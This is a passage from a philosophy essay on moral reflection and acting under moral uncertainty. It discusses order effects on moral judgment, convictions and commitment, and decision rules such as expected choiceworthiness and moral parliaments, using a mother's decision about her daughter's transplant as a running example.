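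Dai asks what people should do with a machine that works this way if it is their only method of solving important problems. They should try to understand it and make copies. If they can't, they should protect it. For philosophy, protection might mean that countries agree to stop technological progress, or that AI systems take their goals from simulated people living in a safe environment. This would give the process more time to settle but no way to tell when it had, so a civilization that refused to act until its reflection was over might never act.

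### Different orders, different values

A process that settles may still settle on different values depending on what happens along the way. In an everyday example from Carlsmith, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might have come to care about quite different things.

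The same thing can happen to someone who thinks alone and makes no logical mistakes. The man with the suit was inclined to believe three things:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save a suit.
2. It is permissible to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child.
3. The two cases do not differ morally.

Any two of these are consistent, but together they imply that the third is false. Suppose he considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it contradicts those he has already accepted.

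| Order | Judgment he rejects | Where he ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | He must save the nearby child, may buy the suit, and thinks the cases differ |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | He must save the nearby child, and may not buy the suit while a distant child needs the money |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | He may buy the suit, and may let the nearby child drown to save one |

The other three orders only swap the first two judgments, which makes no difference. He always rejects the judgment he considers last. All three results are coherent, and he reaches them from the same judgments by the same rule.

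The rule is crude because it ignores how confident he is in each judgment. He could look at all three together and drop the one he is least sure of. The order would then make no difference unless it affected how sure he was, and experiments on moral judgment suggest that it might.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the effect in a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

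Everyone read two trolley cases involving a runaway boxcar. In one, someone diverts it. In the other, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path or by pulling a lever that drops a person there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Diverting the boxcar scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of pushing moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, people were more likely to give the two actions the same rating if diverting came second.

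| People who gave both actions the same rating | Diverting came first | Diverting came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who read about pushing | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who read about dropping | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, both groups | 26% | 56% |

The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had a stable opinion.

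An earlier finding, that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect, did not replicate. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who read about diverting first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who read about pushing first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Philosophers' principles may therefore be more stable than their judgments about cases, which would help anyone trying to bring the two into equilibrium.

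These participants typically spent less than two minutes on each case, so the experiments don't show that people would end up with different values after years of thought. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the result, and were still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people. But the results make it harder to assume that training and a little reflection remove the influence of the order in which people see the cases.

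Wording also affects moral judgments. In the 2015 experiment, participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options mentioned how many would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options mentioned how many would be saved. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found a similar effect in moral philosophers, but also a case where they may do better than other people. In that case, Carl can make noises that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Laypeople's answers about whether he should do so depended on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, while the philosophers' answers did not differ significantly. Wiegmann conceded that this result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting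 for the number of effects tested.

A reader of their article suggested that thought experiments are useful because they reveal our commitments, not because they are evidence of moral truth. Horvath replied that biases would still be a problem, because they can hide a person's actual commitments from her. That is a good answer if she already has a settled commitment. But she may not have one yet if her view of diverting the boxcar depends entirely on which case she read first.

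### Agreement at the end

Long reflection might remove many of these differences. The man who concluded that he could let a child drown to save a suit would probably notice how terrible this was and reconsider. He could also go through his judgments in every order and compare the results, so that no single order determined his conclusion. Carlsmith thinks that, apart from obvious missteps, people might reach similar conclusions whatever order they learn and reflect in. Even if they don't, they may still agree on a lot. For example, Carlsmith's own idealized selves would probably agree that he shouldn't eat bricks.

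Partial agreement is useful only if one combines the results carefully. Each of the man's three judgments appears in two of his three possible end states. If he accepted every judgment that appears in a majority of them, he would accept all three and be back with the contradiction he started with. Requiring unanimity avoids this, because judgments that appear together in every end state must be consistent. All three end states might include, for example, the judgment that he should save a drowning child if he can do so without giving anything up. But nothing they have in common would settle whether he should buy the suit.

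Agreement between people is harder to achieve. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found this even in a model that guarantees every agent an equilibrium. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, draws on Kelly and McGrath's argument that the problem also arises outside reflective equilibrium. People who adjust their confidence exactly as probability theory requires will sometimes come to agree, but from some starting points they never will. So a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that someone has reasoned badly.

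Helton goes further and argues that agreement can be a sign that something has gone wrong. She imagines thousands of philosophers over many centuries who nearly all agree on the central philosophical questions, including how we should live. They might all accept that morality is entirely about maximizing pleasure and argue only about which version of this view is best. She compares them with an equally large and long-lived community whose members never agree on anything important for long. To her, the united community seems to have failed at philosophy in some way, even if nobody there punishes dissent.

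Helton doubts that this reaction is just a preference for the familiar. Philosophers are used to disagreeing, but many find their disagreements embarrassing and would like to have fewer. Another possibility is that the united community is ideal and we just can't imagine how. But Leonardo da Vinci could at least sketch a flying machine centuries before anyone could build one. If we can't form even a rough idea of how our methods would lead an ideal community to agree, Helton thinks the likely explanation is that those methods are completely unsuited to philosophy. She finds this so unappealing that she prefers to conclude the united community is defective.

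Helton's last step is the weakest, because an unappealing conclusion can still be true, and Dai's lack of progress gives this one some support. She also limits her claim to some areas of philosophy, and accepts that people working on practical moral questions may reasonably hope for agreement. The girl's mother, for example, would not be consoled by centuries of productive philosophical debate about her question.

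Carlsmith gives a more direct reason not to treat agreement as proof of success. He imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, no matter which route he takes or how hard he tries to avoid it. His idealized selves would then all agree, but the idea might still be wrong in some sense. It would be hard to explain how, if values are whatever all idealized selves agree on.

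### Knowing the result beforehand

If someone could predict where her reflection would end, she might skip the reflection and adopt those values now. No algorithm can make such predictions for every process that settles on an answer but keeps running. One such process runs a program and outputs "never halts" until the program halts, then switches to "halts". An algorithm that could predict the final output for every program would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no algorithm can do. A particular person's reflection may still be predictable, and friends often know which side someone will take before she does.

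A person shouldn't always make a change as soon as she can foresee it, although London and Mohseni's reflection principle seems to imply that she should. The order experiments show why. Someone about to read the pushing case can predict that she will then judge diverting the boxcar about one point more harshly, on average, than if she had read about diverting first. But once she has read both cases, she will have the same information whichever came first, so the extra harshness can't be due to anything she has learned. She would do better to correct for it, or to read both cases before rating either. If she compares them and notices a real similarity she had missed, she has a reason to change her rating, but she would have the same reason in either order.

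Foresight is also of limited use when different orders of reasoning lead to different conclusions. The man with the suit can predict exactly what he would conclude from each order, but this gives him three conclusions and no reason to prefer one. He can still learn something by comparing them. He will probably find that he can't accept letting the nearby child drown. He then has to choose between giving up expensive suits and finding a moral difference between the two children, and he can't make that choice by predicting his own reasoning.

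There is much better reason to trust a prediction of what someone will conclude if every route of reflection leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the girl's mother learned that she would refuse the second transplant however she reflected and in whatever order she considered the arguments. She could reasonably refuse it now, provided that none of those routes worked by exhausting or deceiving her. But if the doctors then offered a drug that made the treatment half as painful, she would not know whether the conclusion still held, because she would not know the reasons for it. She would need to learn those reasons, and she could then judge them for herself.

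## Committing to values and acting before reflection ends

If the girl's mother waited until no argument or experience could change her mind, she might never decide about the transplant. At some point she has to treat part of her outlook as settled, and she may have to answer the doctors before then.

### Environments and strategies

Lukas Gloor's essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* divides a procedure for reflection into an environment (what a person has to think with) and a strategy (how she uses it). Gloor's favorite environment is a comfortable place, such as a house by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries not to favor any values. A person there could talk to simulated philosophers, or find out what a copy of herself would value if it had read the same books in a different order. Eventually she, or a copy she trusts, has to state her values precisely.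 A more rigid environment might sort people into types with yes-or-no questions, like a personality quiz. This would make some accidents less likely, but Gloor would not want to use it because people would understand too little to control the result.

Strategies range from conservative to open-minded. A person with a conservative strategy already has convictions, which are values or ways of reasoning that she has chosen to protect from further revision. A person with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions. Most people are somewhere in between. The mother, for example, might be convinced that her daughter's interests come before her own and still be open-minded about what those interests are.

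Gloor thinks hardly anyone should be completely conservative or completely open-minded. A completely conservative person gains nothing from reflecting. Reaching an answer means no longer treating the question as open, so a completely open-minded person never reaches one. An open-minded strategy therefore has to become more conservative as it nears its end.

### When to form a conviction

If moral realism is true, a person should form a conviction once she knows enough to recognize the right answer. But Gloor (2022) argues in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* that someone who is unsure what is right should not also be confident that moral realism is true. She has to allow that she may never reach that point. Further study may only show her several defensible ways of caring about others, just as an athlete who studies physiology can learn that marathon runners and sprinters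 are fit in different ways, but not which to become.

A person can't avoid convictions by putting them off until she reflects, because she has to make judgments to set up the reflection. For example, she has to choose between reflecting alone, which may make her lonely, and having companions, whose approval she may start to want. In Gloor's reflection environment, the outside world is on pause, so nobody urgently needs help. Gloor suspects that people there would be more drawn to protecting a distant utopia than to relieving present suffering. If a person is qualified to make these setup choices before she reflects, Gloor sees no reason why she can't also form some moral convictions then. She has much more experience with right and wrong than with designing experiments on copies of herself.

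This argument shows that nobody starts with a completely open mind, but it doesn't show that all early commitments are equally safe. Someone who regrets reflecting alone can invite people the next day, whereas a conviction is meant to make reversal harder. Gloor accepts that there are good and bad reasons on each side.

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a question to later reflection | She has tried to form a view and is still unsure, or suspects that she doesn't yet understand the options | She has never practiced forming views and so never feels ready, or assumes that nothing matters unless moral realism is true |
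| Forming a conviction now | She can't help being confident and understands the rival views well, or she doesn't trust herself to resist unwanted changes while reflecting | She thinks that without moral realism she can't be wrong about her values, or that a rational person must have a complete set of preferences |

One reader asked how any conviction could be safe while people are still so confused about subjects like consciousness, since a persuasive argument against it might always turn up. The only protection the reader could think of was refusing to hear such arguments, which might damage a person's whole way of thinking. Gloor answered that having a conviction means little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and being especially concerned not to change it for reasons one would reject. On this account, an altruist with a conviction would avoid the egoist novel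 but still listen to a friend with a new argument. This makes convictions safer but also closer to ordinary confident opinions.

### When values are under-defined

A person's values are under-defined if no facts about her, including the results of ideal reflection, uniquely determine them. She might still feel undecided after learning everything relevant, or she might reach confident conclusions that differ each time she reflects. Values can be under-defined to different degrees. For example, the mother's values might rule out pointless pain but not determine how much pain an extra month of life is worth.

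Having under-defined values is often harmless, because nothing the person has to do depends on the missing detail. Even when a decision does depend on it, Gloor sees a problem only if the person would have reflected differently had they noticed an assumption they were making. Suppose a man avoids forming opinions on anything experts dispute, because he expects the moral truth to emerge eventually. If he then learns that there may be no such truth, he may wish he had relied more on his own judgment. But a person who knows that their values may stay under-defined, and doesn't mind, has made no mistake.

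She might even stay open-minded so that she could recognize the moral truth if there is one, which Gloor calls wagering on moral realism. She loses little by this if she has no convictions, but someone who has devoted her life to relieving suffering would have to stop treating that aim as settled. Gloor argues that she would be giving up something that matters to her as much as the moral truth would. She cares about the suffering, and would do so whether or not everyone else agreed. This argument is convincing for someone who cares about suffering for its own sake, but not for someone who wants above all to obey an independent moral law.

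### Creating oneself

The mother can't leave her question open indefinitely, even if her values don't settle it. Carlsmith thinks that people in her position must partly create themselves, often here and now, and can't keep trying to approximate the person they would become. He contrasts them with an imaginary robot whose values anyone can learn by reading its program, which states its only goal, to make paperclips. People have only a tangle of feelings, habits and beliefs. If the mother's don't determine how to weigh time against pain, a better-informed version of her would face the same choice.

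The philosopher Ruth Chang, from whom Carlsmith takes some of his terminology, has an account of how such a choice can be more than a guess. She calls the reasons that come from the options themselves, such as the pain and the extra months, "given" reasons. Sometimes these reasons make neither option better, and Chang then describes the options as "on a par" rather than equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but the mother would probably be just as torn if the hospital offered a slightly more comfortable room with the transplant. Chang thinks a person can then commit to one of the options, and that this commitment gives her a new reason to choose it.

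For example, the mother might commit herself to being a parent who spares her child pain. She would then have a new reason to refuse the transplant, and that reason would also bear on later decisions about her daughter's care, whereas a coin toss would decide only whether to go ahead with the transplant.

The mother's commitment may seem arbitrary, since she could equally have created a reason for the other option. On Chang's view, commitment can only settle what given reasons leave open, so the mother could not make it right to let her daughter suffer for nothing. Within those limits, though, another parent could commit to the transplant without making a mistake. Carlsmith points out that a person facing such a choice is not indifferent, as she would be between two identical bales of hay. That explains why the choice feels serious, but it doesn't show that she chose well. A better answer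 is that a commitment, like love for one's hometown, can be worth having even if a different one would have been just as good.

The objection that commitment may be premature is harder to answer, because having no more reasons to find looks the same as not having found them yet. When the mother was deciding what to tell her own mother, honesty and kindness seemed to conflict until she thought of telling her in person. If she had just committed to honesty, she might have telephoned. Before committing, she should look for new options and ask other people what she has missed. She could also commit only to what the decision requires, by refusing this transplant without adopting a general rule about pain, but then she would have less to guide her next time.

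Gloor adds that a conviction doesn't entitle anyone to treat people with other convictions unfairly. An anti-realist who sees her own view as one of several defensible ones has some reason to compromise. If the girl's father commits to the transplant, the mother can think his choice is wrong for their family without thinking he has missed a fact.

### Following the likeliest view or weighing them all

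Someone who isn't ready to commit may still have to act. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare rules for deciding what to do when unsure which moral theory is correct. The "theories" can be single considerations, such as whether killing is as bad as letting someone die, so the rules can also apply to the mother's uncertainty.

Suppose she gives 60% credence to the view that more time is worth having even in pain, and 40% to the view that sparing her daughter pain matters more. The transplant scores +10 on the first view and −20 on the second, and refusing it scores 0 on both. If she follows her favorite theory, the one she finds most credible, she should accept the transplant. The alternative that MacAskill and colleagues defend is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory, and its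 expected value is an average weighted by her credence in each theory:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

This is less than 0, so she should refuse. She should accept only if her credence in the value of more time is above two-thirds.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that uncertainty about morality calls for the same caution as uncertainty about facts. Most people think it wrong to speed around a blind corner, even if there is probably nobody there, because the possible harm is much greater than the benefit of arriving early. In one of their cases, Susan can give a medicine to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or divide it between them, and she is evenly split on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Dividing the medicine is slightly wrong on either view, while giving all of it to one patient is fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Dividing it seems sensible, although someone who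 followed either view alone would give it all to one patient.

The favorite-theory rule also depends on how a person counts theories. The mother might notice that she has been treating the view that more time is good for her daughter and the view that it is good for the family as one. If she gives each 30% credence, sparing pain becomes her favorite at 40%, and under the rule she should refuse the transplant. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two versions as one theory only if the person is certain that they will never disagree about any choice she faces. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she might then have to follow a theory she gives 2% credence over 98 versions of its rival with 1% each, even when all 98 agree about the choice at hand.

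Gustafsson (2022) later found a problem that especially affects people who are still reflecting. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* describes someone who is evenly split between two theories and is about to learn of an argument that will make one of them more credible. Suppose the argument will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She will then choose between a safe option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a risky one, which scores 5 on the newly favored theory and 1 on the other.

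If she always follows her favorite theory, she will take the risk whichever way the argument goes. But if the first theory is true, there is only a 60% chance that the argument will favor it. By that theory's standard, her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The same is true of the second theory. So she can know in advance that her plan is worse than the safe option by the standards of every theory she takes seriously. This is a strong reason for anyone who expects to keep learning not to always follow their favorite theory. Gustafsson also gives a more complicated case in which the choices she will face don't depend on what she learns.

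### Comparing scores across theories

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness also has a problem, because it requires a point on one theory to mean the same as a point on another. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) explains that rescaling a theory's scores doesn't change the theory, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. But rescaling can change what the mother should do under this method.

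| Multiply the scores on the pain-sparing view by | Transplant on that view | Expected score of the transplant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −2 | Refuse |
| 0.75 | −15 | 0 | Either |
| 0.5 | −10 | +2 | Accept |

Nothing in either view determines which row is correct. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a man who thinks a human's welfare matters 10,000 times as much as an animal's, but suspects that the two might matter equally. If they do, it could be because animals matter 10,000 times more than he thought, in which case eating chicken could be gravely wrong, or because humans matter 10,000 times less, in which case eating chicken is no worse than he already believed. They treat these as two distinct theories and let him have some credence in each. This states his uncertainty more exactly, but he still has to decide how to divide his credence between them.

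Another approach rescales the theories so that every theory's scores have the same spread. Gustafsson points out that with only two options, this makes the difference between them the same size on every theory. The mother's two views would then have equal stakes, so she should follow the more credible one and accept the transplant, as under the favorite-theory rule. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by rescaling across a much wider set of possible options, but they then need a way to weight those options.

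Gustafsson doubts that anyone can find a non-arbitrary exchange rate between theories. He still thinks maximizing expected value might be the best approach, because a person who keeps the same rate will never follow a plan that is worse according to all her theories. The mother could pick a rate she finds reasonable and check whether nearby rates change the answer. In her case, the answer changes if she reduces the weight of the pain-sparing view by more than a quarter.

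Large numbers cause a related problem that Makins calls swamping. Suppose the mother were 99% confident in a view on which the transplant scores +10, and gave 1% to a view on which it scores −1,000. The transplant's expected score would be 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so going by expected score, she should refuse because of a view she thinks is only 1% likely to be right.

Makins proposes asking how much a person would desire each option, supposing a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. The mother would ask how badly she would want to refuse if she were sure that sparing pain mattered more. This suits value uncertainty well because the numbers all measure the same person's desires, and a theory can't decide the outcome just because it assigns enormous values. But Makins wants these desires to reflect self-interest as well as moral commitment, so a selfish person could discount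 any demanding theory. Someone unsure of her values may also be unsure how strongly she would desire each option.

### Letting the views bargain

In a moral parliament, a person imagines delegates for each moral view, their numbers proportional to her credence in that view, who bargain over what she should do. Each delegate needs to compare outcomes only by their own view's standards, so nobody has to find a common scale for comparing value across views.

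Suppose the girl could also have a milder experimental drug. It scores +16 on the view that more time is worth having and −5 on the pain-sparing view, and the two treatments' scores can be added together. In one version of the parliament, if the delegates can't agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything.

| Outcome | More time (60 delegates) | Sparing pain (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
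| Both treatments | 26 | −25 |
| Transplant only | 10 | −20 |
| **Drug only** | **16** | **−5** |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement: 60% chance of both, 40% of neither | 15.6 | −15 |

Giving the girl only the drug is the one outcome that both groups prefer to no agreement. It also has the highest expected choiceworthiness on the original scale, at 7.6, but the delegates can find it without using that scale.

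They succeed because they have two decisions to trade. If the transplant were the only decision, the groups would disagree about it and have nothing to offer each other. The mother would be left with a 60% chance of accepting, or with a majority vote that matches her favorite theory. A parliament is therefore more useful for planning a long course of care than for a single yes or no. If the fallback is a random decision, the parliament is also vulnerable to the threats Cederborg described.

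### Keeping options open

The mother may be able to postpone the choice. Suppose her daughter is comfortable, the transplant will remain possible for another month, and the mother expects to find out by then which of her two views she holds. She has a 60% chance of accepting a transplant worth 10 and a 40% chance of refusing it, which is worth 0. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 6, compared with 0 for refusing for good today and −2 for accepting today. She should wait unless the delay would do more than 6 points of harm.

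MacAskill and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate how much money moral inquiry is worth. They imagine the head of a foundation who is about to spend $10 million on preventing malaria, which will provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. She thinks there is a 1% chance that keeping hens out of cages matters enough for the same money to do as much good as 3.8 million such years. Learning for certain whether it does would give her a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million years, or 37,000 on average. At $100 per year of healthy life, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out. The figure would be lower in practice because moral inquiry hardly ever ends in certainty.

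Someone whose values are under-defined might wait for an answer that never comes. This is one reason to limit reflection by weighing what she expects to gain from more of it against what she expects to lose. Waiting can also prevent her from getting things that depend on commitment. Someone who keeps every career open never becomes good at any of them, and on Chang's account, a person who never commits herself never gets the reasons that commitment would give her.

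The mother could take her daughter home for the month and ask the hospital to keep the transplant available. During that time, she could talk to other families and look for options she has missed. If she were still no closer to an answer at the end, she would have some evidence that her given reasons had run out, and so better grounds for committing herself than she has today.
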